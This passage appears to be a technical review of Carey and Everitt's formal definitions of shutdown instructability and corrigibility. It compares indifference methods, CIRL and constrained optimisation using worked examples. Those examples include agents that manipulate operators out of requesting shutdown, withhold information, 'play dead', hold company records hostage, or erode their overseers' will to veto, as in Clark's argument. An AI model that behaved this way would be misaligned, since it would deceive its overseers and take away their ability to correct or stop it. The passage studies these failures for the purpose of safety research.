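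How often a vigilant human has to ask for shutdown depends on what they know. A human who knows nothing can be vigilant by asking every time, but then gets no use out of the agent. Carey and Everitt point out that people who know more about what the agent will do can be vigilant while asking less often. Suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −30 with probability 0.3, and shutdown is worth 0. The plan is worth −2 on average, so a vigilant human who can't tell the two cases apart must stop it. A human who can tell them apart stops only the bad plans and gets 7 on average.

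It is less clear that ensured vigilance makes the agent share what it knows. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown, but this seems too strong. Suppose the bad outcome in the example is −20 instead of −30, so that the plan is worth 1 on average. If the agent hides which case applies, the human has no reason to stop it and counts as vigilant without ordering a shutdown. The agent is obedient, and it is cautious if shutting it down is worth 0. It is therefore shutdown instructable, although in three cases out of ten it has avoided a shutdown by withholding information. The human gets 1 on average and could have had 7. The definition does rule out hiding information when the plan would be harmful on average, given what the human still knows.

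### Why the three conditions guarantee a non-negative result

Carey and Everitt prove that any shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. The argument is short:

1. Take any information x that the human might have, and suppose that the agent's policy is worse there than shutting down, so that E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x].
2. Since the human is vigilant, they ask for shutdown.
3. Since the agent is obedient, the system shuts down.
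4. If the system shuts down anyway, setting S to 0 by hand changes nothing, so E[U | x] = E[U₀ | x]. This contradicts the supposition.
5. So E[U | x] is at least E[U₀ | x] whatever the human knows, and averaging over every x gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀].
6. Caution says that E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

The published proof is slightly longer because it puts the situations in which a vigilant human would have to ask into a separate group and shows that the agent shuts down in all of them. Step 4 shows that this group is empty because, as explained above, a human has nothing to object to if the agent is certain to stop.

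None of the conditions can simply be dropped. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate its users but always does the opposite of what they ask is cautious and has vigilant users, but it averages −1/2. A chatbot that manipulates its users and then obeys them is obedient and cautious, but it also averages −1/2. The payroll agent is obedient and has a vigilant manager, but the company loses 4.

Step 3 uses only requests that the human actually makes, so weak shutdown instructability is enough for this result. The chatbot that watches faces does its users no harm on average as long as their faces match their requests. Full obedience has an advantage only when something changes, so the case for it rests on non-obstruction, not on this proof.

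The guarantee also does not cover usefulness. An agent that always shuts down immediately is shutdown instructable if shutting down is harmless, so developers who want a useful agent have to require usefulness separately.

### How close this comes to the 2015 criteria

For shutdown, obedience covers all of Soares and colleagues' criteria except the ban on manipulation. The agent must shut down on request, the request must reach S, and S is 0 only when the agent's subagents have stopped too.

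Obedience is stricter about repairs than the original, which allows an agent merely to report a broken button. If the loose wire carries the shutdown request, an agent that leaves it loose breaks the link between H and S and is disobedient, whether it would have to give up 0.01 or 9 to make the repair. A report helps only if somebody fixes the wire in time. The list left open how much the agent should give up for a repair. Obedience requires the repair however much the agent must give up, a condition that Soares and colleagues were wary of imposing.

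The match is weakest on manipulation. The agent must not leave the human silent when silence is harmful, but it may manipulate the human's mood, preferences or other instructions if it does enough good at the same time. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. Suppose the cure is worth 100 to them and losing the computing power harms them by 20. Letting the agent continue is then worth 80, so a vigilant human has no reason to stop it. The agent might even manipulate people into being vigilant, if its other work makes up for the harm. Soares and colleagues' criterion forbids all of this manipulation because it makes no exception for offsetting benefits.

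Shutdown instructability also leaves out the agent's intentions. Formalising the 2015 ban on *attempts* to manipulate would probably require a formal theory of intention. Several exist, but Carey and Everitt preferred a behavioural definition because it is easier to test.

The choice has two drawbacks. A chatbot that tries to manipulate its user with a lie still passes if the user sees through the lie and asks it to stop, and it stops. A chatbot that is honest but confuses its user fails if the user then forgets to ask it to stop, even though it attempted no manipulation. For predicting how an agent will behave with a more gullible user, knowing that it lied is more useful than knowing that it passed.

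The claim about testing also holds better for obedience than for the other conditions. An evaluator can issue shutdown requests and count how often the system stops, though no finite number of trials can show that it stops with probability one. If the system stops in all 300 independent trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's utility, so checking them requires knowing what is good for the human, which the overseers are often unsure about.

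Finally, shutdown instructability is a property of an agent and a human together. The same agent, with the same code, can have it with one overseer and lack it with another. A developer therefore can't certify the agent once for all uses. The certificate would have to specify who will use the agent and in what circumstances.

### Stopping without being asked

Depending on requests is a burden. Somebody has to supervise the agent all the time, and in some settings nobody can. Other proposals would have an AI system act on its overseer's values without waiting for instructions, as a trustee is supposed to act for a beneficiary. Carey and Everitt call the version of this for shutdown "shutdown alignment". A policy is shutdown aligned if, for every x that can occur:

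if E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x], then P(S=0 | x) = 1

The condition no longer includes the request H. The agent must shut down when it should, whether or not anyone asks, and it may shut down more often than it has to. In practice, such an agent would probably infer what people want from earlier interactions or other data.

The formula simplifies by the same reasoning as in the proof above. If the agent is certain to shut down given x, then E[U | x] and E[U₀ | x] are equal, so the "if" clause is false. The condition therefore holds only when the "if" clause is never true. A shutdown-aligned agent is one whose behaviour is never worse than shutting down, given anything the human might know. A shutdown-aligned agent that is also cautious is beneficial.

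Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse doesn't hold, as the chatbot example shows. The next table applies the definitions to all eight of its policies. All eight are cautious, because shutting down is always worth 0 to the user.

| Policy | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, do what the user asks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
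| Don't manipulate, do the opposite | No | Yes | No | No | −1/2 |
| Don't manipulate, always continue | No | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Don't manipulate, always shut down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Manipulate, do what the user asks | Yes | No | No | No | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, always continue | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Manipulate, always shut down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

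The chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask is shutdown aligned. It knows that its manipulation reverses every request, so it can infer what the user really wants. The users even count as vigilant, because nobody is ever worse off than they would be after a shutdown. The chatbot fails only on obedience, because it keeps talking with probability one if someone forces a stop request.

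The last row is also odd. A chatbot that manipulates its users for no reason and then shuts down is shutdown instructable, because manipulation does not itself lower U in the model. A modeller who thinks manipulation hurts people has to include that harm in U.

### When an aligned agent has to obey

An agent could be shutdown aligned without taking instructions if it always knew what the human needed. Carey and Everitt ask when it would have to take instructions after all. Their Theorem 10 says that a shutdown-aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if:

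- the agent doesn't shut down in every case;
- its second decision settles whether the system shuts down, so that D2 = S;
- it is uncertain about the human's values, in the sense that if the human asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, shutdown may be the better option;
- it is cautious.

Suppose a user who knows their own mind asks the chatbot to stop, and the chatbot thinks there is only a 1% chance that they really dislike the conversation. An agent that maximised the user's expected utility might carry on, but this uncertainty means a shutdown-aligned agent has to stop. It can't tell the cases where the user dislikes the conversation from the rest, so if it carried on whenever it saw this evidence, it would also carry on in that 1% of cases, where it would do worse than by shutting down.

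The manipulating chatbot has no such uncertainty, so it does not need to obey. After its manipulation, it can be certain that a user who asks it to stop likes the conversation. Under the theorem, an agent can therefore avoid the need to obey by learning enough about people, whether or not it does so honestly.

The conclusion is limited to weak instructability, since nothing in the argument makes the agent obey a request that a vigilant human wouldn't have made. A shutdown-aligned agent never does worse than a shutdown, so its human is automatically vigilant, and the proof only has to show that the agent obeys the requests it receives.

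The theorem's statement also has a flaw. Its formula for uncertainty requires some chance that E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] under the agent's actual policy, but the simpler form of the definition shows that this chance is always zero for a shutdown-aligned agent. Taken literally, the uncertainty condition therefore fails for every shutdown-aligned agent that anyone ever asks to stop, and the theorem covers only agents that never receive a request. Carey and Everitt presumably meant to compare continuing with stopping, as the argument about the 1% chance does. That idea looks sound, but the formula must be corrected before the theorem applies to agents that do receive requests.

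### If the human had wanted something else

Benefit and shutdown alignment both take the human's values as given. A person in control of a machine should also be able to change their mind. Alex Turner proposed a test of this kind, called "non-obstruction", in 2020 and suggested that it is the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. In a comment, Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

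Carey and Everitt formalize these suggestions. They hold the agent's policy fixed and replace the function that determines U, to represent new values, and the function that determines H, to represent the new requests that come with those values. For example, a user who used to dislike the chatbot might come to like it and stop asking it to go away. The policy is non-obstructive for a given set of such changes if E[U] ≥ E[U₀] after each of them, meaning that the human would do at least as well in expectation with the agent running as with it shut down.

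Only an agent that always shuts down could pass this test for every imaginable change. If the human's new values also made them fail to notice emergencies, an agent that runs until asked to stop would keep running through those emergencies. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human remains vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before. They prove in Theorem 14 that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance.

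One direction follows from the earlier proof. By assumption, the human is still vigilant after the change. The agent is still obedient, because do(H=0) overrides whatever new rule the human uses for making requests, and a change to U comes too late to affect whether the system shuts down. Together, vigilance and obedience imply E[U] ≥ E[U₀].

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an agent that lacks one of the two properties and construct a human whom it would obstruct. If the human fails to ask for shutdown in some situations where they should, the constructed human has the same habits and suffers enormously whenever the agent keeps running in those situations. If the human is vigilant but the agent would ignore a request in some situation, the constructed human makes a request in that situation and suffers greatly from being ignored. For example, suppose an agent is worth 1 to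 its user and would ignore a stop request in one situation out of every thousand. A user who asks in exactly that situation and loses 10,000 by being ignored averages 0.999 − 10, or about −9, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

This is why the definition of shutdown instructability requires a probability of one. Any lapse, however rare, leaves some possible human worse off than if the agent had never run. But the theorem covers every possible utility function, including that of someone who minds being ignored ten thousand times as much as they value the agent's help. An agent that obeys 99.9% of requests fails the definition, yet it may still be non-obstructive for every change of mind that anyone is likely to have.

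The theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance. If an overseer never uses the button, this restriction excludes the changes of mind for which one would most want a guarantee. In the earlier example, the user never asks for anything, and the chatbot stops when they look bored. The chatbot is obedient and the user counts as vigilant, so the theorem applies. But suppose the user's values change, so that they dislike conversations that make them look happy. The chatbot keeps talking and the user still doesn't ask it to stop, so the user is no longer vigilant and the theorem doesn't cover the change.

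#### How the manipulating chatbot fails

Shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt's counterexample is the chatbot that manipulates and inverts, but with a user who no longer cares about the conversation and just wants the chatbot to obey. Their figures follow if this user gets a utility of 1 when S matches H and −1 when it doesn't. As before, the user's requests depend on L and the chatbot inverts them.

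| L | Request after manipulation | What the chatbot does | User's utility | Utility if it shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Continues | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | Continue | Stops | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | | −1 | 0 |

The chatbot averages −1, while shutdown gives 0, so the chatbot is obstructive. The change preserves vigilance, because the only users who would do better with a shutdown are the ones who ask for it. The chatbot that respects and obeys always gives 1 to the same kind of user.

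Few people may want obedience for its own sake, but the chatbot also fails after a more ordinary change. Suppose users keep their original tastes but become immune to the manipulation, so that they ask to stop exactly when they dislike the conversation. The chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask, so it keeps talking to users who want to leave and stops talking to those who want to stay, for an average of −1/2. Its good results depended on an accurate theory of its users, who had no way to tell it when that theory became outdated.

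Shutdown alignment might guarantee non-obstruction under some narrower restriction on how people can change, but shutdown instructability would then guarantee it too, because all shutdown instructable policies are shutdown aligned. Carey and Everitt conclude that instructability protects people against a strictly larger set of changes than alignment does, and that this supports Turner's and Dennis's idea. This wider protection also gives people a reason to want an obedient agent even if the agent already knows exactly what they value, since their values may change.

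Non-obstruction isn't enough by itself, however. It compares the agent with shutdown, so an agent can pass by making shutdown worse. The payroll agent costs the company 4 when shutdown would cost 10, so it counts as non-obstructive. Theorem 14 doesn't include caution, so designers have to add it separately.

Strict non-obstruction can also forbid good trade-offs. Suppose people aren't sure which of two sets of values they hold. Without the agent, they would get 10 under the first set and 2 under the second. The agent has a plan that would give them 9.9 under the first and 9 under the second. Most people would accept the plan, but it leaves them slightly worse off under the first set, so an agent that carries it out whichever values they hold is obstructive. An obedient agent with a vigilant overseer avoids the problem, because an overseer who turned out to hold the first set of values could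 stop the plan.

### Later uses of the definitions

Obedience covers unexpected requests, but only within one model of the world. It doesn't establish whether an agent that shuts down properly in testing will also do so in a slightly different setting. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) address that question in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, using a weaker definition. They model the world as a set of states that the agent moves between by choosing actions. Some states are "safe", meaning the agent can't leave them once it has entered. Under their definition, an agent doesn't resist shutdown if it ends up in a safe state.

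Gunter and colleagues describe shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced than their own property, and compare the two condition by condition. An agent with their property need not obey shutdown requests or ensure that the human makes them. It may resist for a while and improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. They can add something like caution by counting a state as safe only if shutting down there is harmless.

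In exchange, they get results about whether an agent stays safe when its setting changes. Suppose that every policy whose reward is within some margin of the best possible reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within half that margin does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless the agent "plays dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. A tiny change to the setting can create such a state, and an agent that was safe may then never shut down. For systems such as language models, which may not be maximising any reward, they instead bound how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs drift away from those used in testing. They suggest that such results could let developers who have a corrigible agent in a restricted setting extend their confidence to a new setting.

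The property they carry over is weak, though. A chatbot satisfies it even if it talks its user out of pressing stop for an hour before switching itself off. No comparable theorem exists for shutdown instructability, and one would be harder to prove because both the agent's obedience and the human's vigilance would have to carry over to the new setting.

Vigilance concerns a different risk, that overseers still have a working off switch but have stopped using it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) separates people's capacity to override an agent from their propensity to do so, and argues that an agent with good goals may still want to reduce the propensity. An agent that aims at human welfare would defeat its own goal by destroying humanity, but it may gain by managing the few people who hold the switch, who might otherwise interrupt useful work because of legal liability or political pressure.

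The argument depends on the overseers being a small share of the people the agent serves. Suppose 1,000 overseers control an agent that serves 10 million people. Even if managing the overseers destroyed all their welfare, total welfare would fall by only about 0.01%, so on Clark's reckoning the agent does more good than harm if avoiding interruptions adds more than that. This assumes that welfare adds up across people, that only the overseers are harmed, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected. The last assumption is the easiest to dispute, because an agent that expects its overseers to catch some of its mistakes has a reason to keep them alert, and a larger population doesn't weaken that reason. Clark accepts that people disagree about how many real systems have such settled goals.

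Obedience doesn't distinguish overseers who trust an agent for good reason from overseers it has captured, because the shutdown switch works in both cases. Vigilance sometimes does. Overseers who stay silent are vigilant if the agent's behaviour is no worse than a shutdown, given what they know, but not if they have the information to recognise that it is doing harm.

But the case that concerns Clark most would pass. The agent in that case pursues human welfare competently, so letting it continue really is better than stopping it, and overseers who have lost the will to object still count as vigilant. An agent that keeps its overseers poorly informed makes the condition even easier to satisfy, since the formula measures their vigilance only against the information they have. The capture itself would count against the agent only if U included the value people place on being able to say no.

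## Four algorithms compared side by side

Carey and Everitt apply these definitions to the policies that four methods select: utility indifference, causal indifference, CIRL and their own new method, constrained optimisation. They distinguish the human's utility, U, from the reward the agent maximises, R, which may be a poor guide to U. The indifference methods use two rewards, R_N for normal operation and R_S for shutdown, which correspond to U_N and U_S in the earlier papers.

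The chatbot example shows how the four methods differ. Suppose R_N is 1 if the chatbot keeps talking and 0 if it stops, and R_S is −k if it keeps talking and 0 if it stops, for some positive number k. The functions given earlier then determine what each method chooses:

| Method | What the chatbot does | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise talking time | Always continues; may or may not manipulate | 0 |
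| Utility indifference | Does what the user asks; may or may not manipulate | 1/2 or −1/2 |
| Causal indifference | Does what the user asks; may or may not manipulate | 1/2 or −1/2 |
| CIRL | Either respects and obeys, or manipulates and does the opposite | 1/2 |
| Constrained optimisation of talking time | Respects and obeys | 1/2 |

The indifference methods make the chatbot obey, but they score manipulation and honesty equally. CIRL always serves the user well here, but it scores the chatbot that the user controls the same as the one that guesses right. Only constrained optimisation selects the policy that respects and obeys the user. In the other three methods, a tiny extra reward for manipulating would break the tie the wrong way, as happens in both of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples.

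### Utility indifference

In the framework's notation, a utility-indifferent agent maximises

E[H × R_N + (1 − H) × (R_S + f)], where f = E[R_N | H=1] − E[R_S | H=0]

H switches between the two rewards and is 1 unless the human asks for shutdown. The compensation f depends only on the agent's first decision, D1. The published algorithm has R_N + f in the shutdown branch. This must be a slip, because an agent with that objective would have no reason to stop when asked.

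As in the 2015 model, the compensation makes the agent choose D1 as if no request will come, so it maximises E[R_N | H=1]. Proposition 16 says that for some k, the method returns a weakly shutdown instructable policy if:

- every policy whose first decision is best for R_N in this sense ensures that the human is vigilant;
- after any such first decision, the agent can still obey the requests that actually occur;
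- under every policy, the human might ask for shutdown and might not;
- under every policy, shutdown leaves the human with non-negative expected utility.

The proof assumes vigilance and caution. The agent can still obey when it reaches D2, and a large enough k makes obeying its best choice. Any positive k is enough if the agent always sees the request clearly, but the size of k matters if the agent might misread it. Suppose a garbled message has a 10% chance of being a shutdown request, and continuing is worth 10 if it isn't. Continuing then scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × k, so the agent stops only if k is above 90. If the chance is 1%, k must be above 990. An agent with such a large penalty will stop after many messages that weren't shutdown requests, which the proposition allows because it doesn't require the agent to be useful.

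Because the proposition requires that both requests remain possible, it excludes an important case, an agent that can prevent anyone from ever asking for shutdown. If such an agent locks the door to the room with the button, E[R_S | H=0] is an average over cases that never happen, so the compensation is undefined.

The condition on caution is stricter than the proof requires, because it covers every policy available to the agent rather than only the one the method returns. Even a condition limited to that policy could hold only by luck, because the objective does not discourage the payroll agent from encrypting the company's records.

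The least plausible condition is that the agent can still obey no matter what it did first. The building-site agent violates this condition by leaving out the stop command, and raising k doesn't help, because the compensation grows by the same amount.

### Causal indifference

A causally indifferent agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)]

Carey and Everitt describe both kinds of indifference as cutting the path from D1 to H in the agent's planning. Under utility indifference, the agent always imagines a request that lets it continue, while under causal indifference it has to plan for both possible requests.

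Proposition 17 says that for some k, causal indifference returns a fully shutdown instructable policy if:

- for all large enough k, the policies with the highest score ensure vigilance and are cautious;
- at least one obedient policy exists.

Causal indifference places a much weaker condition on obedience than utility indifference does. It needs only *some* policy that obeys, whereas utility indifference needs obedience to remain possible after *every* first decision that suits the agent's normal goal. On the building site, leaving the stop command out scores 100 − k, because the machines keep running when the agent imagines a shutdown request. Including it scores 99, so any k above 1 makes the agent include the command. For the same reason, the agent avoids building other subagents that won't stop. Causal indifference also deals with the simple version's problem of scale, because designers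 can raise k until preparing for shutdown outweighs anything in R_N.

Causal indifference also secures full rather than weak obedience. The agent considers what would happen if someone forced a request in any situation, so it prepares even for requests the human would never make. For the same reason, the method still works if one of the requests never occurs in practice.

However, an obedient policy has to shut down with probability one, and real switches sometimes fail. Suppose the agent's best available switch works 99.9% of the time and the agent could raise this to 99.99%. The improvement is worth 0.0009 × k, so if k is 100,000, the agent would give up 90 units of normal reward for it. This is close to the behaviour that Soares and colleagues feared from an agent told to preserve its shutdown button at all costs.

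A more serious weakness is that both propositions assume the best policies keep the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt call this a "bridging assumption". It has to be assumed because vigilance depends on U and on what the human knows, and neither appears in R_N or R_S. Indifference removes the agent's reason to influence the request, but the agent can still influence it as a side effect of something it does for another reason.

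### Example 25: manipulation as a side effect

Carey and Everitt's first counterexample involves such a side effect. Half of all operators want the agent to continue (L=1) and half want it to stop (L=0). The agent gets a small extra reward, γ, for manipulating the operator. For instance, it might flatter them to get better ratings. When an operator wants the agent to stop, manipulation also keeps them from saying so half the time.

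The formulas printed with the example don't match this description. They make manipulated operators' requests *more* accurate, and they give the human negative utility from continuing even when the human wants to continue. The request also determines S directly, so the agent's second decision has no effect. With the printed formulas, manipulation gives the human −1/2, but the published result is −1/4.

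Three changes fit the description and reproduce the published result. Let ε be a fair coin toss that determines whether manipulation would work on this operator. Then:

- H = 1 if L = 1, or if the agent manipulates and ε = 1; otherwise H = 0;
- S = D2;
- U = S × (4L − 3), so continuing is worth 1 to an operator who wants it and −3 to one who doesn't.

The agent's normal reward is γ for manipulating plus 1 for continuing, and its shutdown reward is negative if it continues. Under utility indifference, manipulating and then obeying is worth 1 + γ, while obeying without manipulation is worth 1. The causal score gives the same totals. (The published maximum for the causal score is higher, but it treats the shutdown reward as a bonus for stopping instead of a penalty for continuing, which doesn't affect the choice.) Both agents therefore manipulate the operator and then do exactly what the operator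 asks:

| Operator | Probability | Request after manipulation | Agent | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to continue | 1/2 | Continue | Continues | 1 |
| Wants to stop; manipulation fails | 1/4 | Stop | Stops | 0 |
| Wants to stop; manipulation works | 1/4 | Continue | Continues | −3 |
| Average | | | | −1/4 |

An agent that obeyed without manipulating would give the human 1/2, and one that shut down immediately would give 0. An agent that maximised its normal reward would manipulate the human and ignore every request, giving them −1. So indifference improves on maximising normal reward, but not enough to make the agent worth running.

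The example isolates the bridging assumption because every other condition in both propositions holds. The agent can always obey, both requests occur, and shutdown is harmless. Increasing k changes nothing, since the agent already obeys every request it receives.

The result also depends entirely on the sign of γ. If manipulation lowers the agent's utility even slightly, both methods leave the operator alone and the human gets 1/2. Developers who want to rely on indifference therefore need a reason to think that keeping operators well informed also serves the agent's task. That may be true of a factory robot that rarely talks to anyone, but it is a poor assumption for a chatbot whose reward depends on keeping people interested.

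### CIRL

CIRL's objective is the shortest of the four, since the agent simply maximises E[U]. The algorithm takes as its input the whole shutdown problem, including how the human's requests depend on their values, L. Proposition 18 says that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned if:

- it can work out the human's values from what it observes;
- its second decision determines whether the system shuts down;
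- the human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better;
- it knows everything the human knows when making the request.

Most of this follows from the objective. An agent that maximises U and can always choose to stop will never do worse than stopping, given what it knows. If it also knows everything the human knows, it will never do worse than stopping given what the human knows, which is what shutdown alignment requires.

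This argument doesn't use the condition about unnecessary requests. The condition seems to be there because the published proof shows something slightly different, that the agent stops whenever a vigilant human would have asked it to. If the human asks for shutdown only when continuing is no better than stopping, though, the agent can infer from a request that it won't gain by continuing. It will therefore stop, except perhaps when the two options are equally good.

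Carey and Everitt take a different route from CIRL to obedience. They combine Proposition 18 with Theorem 10, under which an aligned agent must follow instructions if it is uncertain about the human's values. The two results fit together awkwardly because under Proposition 18 the agent knows those values, while Theorem 10 requires it to be uncertain about them.

The least plausible condition is that the agent can work out the human's values. It infers them from the human's words and behaviour, so it needs an accurate account of how these reflect what the human wants. It may be completely confident in a false account.

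### Example 26: the wrong model of the operator

In the second counterexample, an operator has one of three equally likely preferences. Preference 0 is for the agent to shut down, and preferences 1 and 2 are for two different tasks. If the agent doesn't manipulate the operator, the operator reports this preference accurately. Manipulation changes the report of one kind of operator from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 0.

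The paper describes its other kind of operator inconsistently. According to the text, this operator reports accurately even after manipulation. According to the caption, manipulation changes the report "differently", and in the formula it shifts the report by two places. The shift by two must be the intended version, because the paper's stated best policy for this operator is to manipulate and then add one to the report, which recovers the true preference only if manipulation moved the report by two. If the operator reported accurately, that policy would always pick the wrong action.

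The formulas have two other problems. First, they make the report depend on whether the system shuts down, which would put a loop in the diagram, so the report must depend on manipulation instead. Second, the utility formula gives the human 1 for the right task and −1 for the wrong one, plus 1 whenever the agent has manipulated them and keeps running. That extra 1 cancels the loss from a wrong task, so an agent with the wrong model would average 0, the same as shutdown, rather than the published −2/3. Adding the extra 1 only when the agent does the right task gives exactly −2/3. The right task is then worth 2 after manipulation and 1 without it, and a wrong task is always worth −1.

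Suppose a CIRL agent is sure that manipulation shifts reports by one place. It manipulates the operator, adds two to the report to undo the shift, and expects an average of (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4/3. But the actual operator's reports shift by two:

| True preference | Report after manipulation | What the agent does | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shut down) | 2 | Task 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 (shut down) | Task 2 | −1 |
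| 2 | 1 | Shuts down | 0 |
| Average | | | −2/3 |

An agent that doesn't manipulate and does what the operator reports gets 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 2/3 with either kind of operator. It needs no theory of how manipulation distorts reports, because it never distorts them. (The text's version, with an operator who reports accurately whatever happens, also leads to an average of −2/3 for the agent with the wrong model, so little depends on which reading is right.)

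The agent would not have manipulated this operator if it had been unsure enough about which kind of operator it faced. If it assigns probability p to the kind it expects, manipulating and correcting the report has an expected value of 4/3 × p − 2/3 × (1 − p), or 2p − 2/3. This beats honest obedience only if p is above 2/3. An agent that was 90% sure would therefore manipulate the operator, with an expected value of 1.13, but one that thought the two kinds equally likely would not.

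Carey and Everitt also use the example to argue that CIRL can be obstructive under changes that preserve the human's vigilance. This argument doesn't quite work, because an operator with preference 0 loses 1 when the agent runs but reports 2 instead of asking for shutdown, and so isn't vigilant. The chatbot that manipulates and does the opposite already establishes the general point. The example does show how badly an agent aligned with one operator can treat another. When the operator with preference 1 asks for shutdown, the agent starts the wrong task.

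The trial period of obedience that Milli and colleagues suggested may not catch such errors. In Carey's example, a human repeatedly picks the better of two actions, but the agent's model wrongly represents the two as a single action, and the agent always performs the worse one. Its predictions are perfect throughout the trial because it can't tell the two choices apart. After the trial, it takes the worse action forever. If the better action is shutting down, the agent will ignore every later instruction to stop.

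### Constrained optimisation

Since none of these methods guarantees shutdown instructability without strong assumptions, Carey and Everitt propose writing the definition into the algorithm. The agent maximises E[R], for any reward R, subject to the constraints of obedience, ensured vigilance and caution.

The algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy if any policy meets all three constraints (Proposition 19). The proof is one line, because the algorithm selects only from shutdown instructable policies. A policy that meets the constraints usually exists, since always shutting down at once satisfies them wherever immediate shutdown works and does no harm. But none exists in a case like an electricity grid if every available way of stopping leaves people worse off than the neutral level.

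In Example 25, the algorithm can no longer combine manipulation with obedience, because some manipulated operators would stay silent when they should ask for shutdown. If R is the agent's normal reward, honest obedience earns 1/2 on average, from the half of operators who let the agent continue. The agent could also manipulate and then always shut down, which earns γ and meets every constraint. So it obeys honestly if γ is below 1/2. If γ is larger, it manipulates people and shuts down, which still satisfies the guarantee but makes the agent useless, leaving people with 0.

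#### The human's utility as an input

Carey and Everitt raise the main objection themselves. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, U, so designers who applied the constraints directly would need U as well as an accurate model of the world. If they had U, they could build an agent that maximised it, and instructions would matter much less. Researchers wanted corrigibility for cases where programmers get U wrong, so an algorithm that takes U as an input doesn't meet that need.

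The constraints can fail to protect operators from a mistake in U. Suppose the designers of the agent in Example 25 think that continuing is worth 0.1 to operators who want to stop, when its true value is −3. By their calculation, nobody needs to ask for shutdown, so every operator counts as vigilant. The agent then manipulates and obeys, and its operators get −1/4, the same as under indifference.

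A mistaken model of the operator can do the same. In Example 26, suppose the designers expect manipulation to shift reports by one place. The agent could manipulate, do task 1 when it hears 2, and shut down otherwise. By the designers' calculation, this policy meets all three constraints and gives the operator 2/3, the same as honest obedience, so the agent would choose it if manipulation brought a slightly larger benefit. With the other operator it averages −1/3, half the CIRL agent's loss, because the constrained agent stops for the operator who asks it to, even when the rest of the model is wrong.

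Carey and Everitt reply that developers already have methods that aim at something like vigilance and caution without a full account of human values, and that the definition now gives those methods a precise target. For vigilance, they suggest that:

- AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human;
- developers could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans;
- indifference methods could remove incentives to lie;
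- interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could detect lies.

For caution, they point to methods that reward an agent for keeping its effects small or reversible, which don't require knowing the human's exact values. They expect existing methods to fall short in some cases because the definition requires vigilance with probability one, and they leave open how close a method must come to meeting that requirement.

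Their own proof suggests an answer. If the agent is obedient but the human sometimes fails to ask when they should, each lapse can cost at most the largest amount by which continuing could be worse than stopping. So

E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − (probability of a lapse) × (largest expected loss in a lapse)

In Example 25, a lapse happens a quarter of the time and causes a loss of 3, so the human's average payoff is at least −3/4. The actual average is −1/4. If a debate between advisers cut lapses to 1%, the minimum would rise to −0.03. To use this formula, developers need only a cap on the possible loss, which is far less than knowing all of U. They could estimate the lapse rate by assigning preferences and payoffs to participants in an experiment and counting how often the participants let a harmful plan continue. But if a system could cause a catastrophe, no reasonable cap exists, and even a very low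 lapse rate gives the human no useful guarantee.

The reply therefore makes the target useful for evaluating methods but doesn't provide a method. In 2024, Gunter and colleagues still described corrigibility as an open problem.

### The comparison

| Algorithm | Property secured | Conditions | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | Pursuing the normal goal keeps the human vigilant and leaves obedience possible; both requests can always occur; shutdown is always harmless | Leaves the stop command out of its machinery; manipulates the operator in Example 25 |
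| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | The best policies keep the human vigilant and shutdown harmless; some policy is obedient | Manipulates the operator in Example 25 |
| CIRL | Shutdown alignment | The agent can work out the human's values and knows what the human knows; it controls shutdown; the human never asks needlessly | Averages −2/3 in Example 26 when it has the wrong model of the operator |
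| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | Some policy meets all three constraints; designers can calculate them, which requires U | None if the inputs are right; a wrong U or a wrong model of the operator lets manipulation through |

The table supports a ranking that the original papers couldn't. Causal indifference secures a stronger property than utility indifference, and it doesn't require that obedience survive every first decision. It improves on utility indifference in how it treats the shutdown mechanism, but not in how it treats the human. Soares and colleagues could discover the problem with the shutdown mechanism because their 2015 model included subagents, but they couldn't have calculated the harm in Example 25 because the model had no term for what the human wanted.

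CIRL doesn't fit into this ranking because its agent does harm for a different reason. The indifferent agent in Example 25 harms the operator because its objective ignores the operator's interests. The CIRL agent in Example 26 tries to serve those interests but does harm because its model of the operator is wrong. Making it ignore its influence on requests wouldn't correct that model, and making an indifferent agent care more about people's values would expose it to CIRL's errors.

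All four methods depend on the human's values somewhere. The indifference methods assume that pursuing R_N won't leave people silent when they are being harmed. CIRL requires the agent to learn those values, and constrained optimisation requires the designers to supply them. Only for obedience can designers do without knowing what the human wants, because raising k in causal indifference can secure an obedient policy if one exists.

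## Comparing proposals by the assumption they give up

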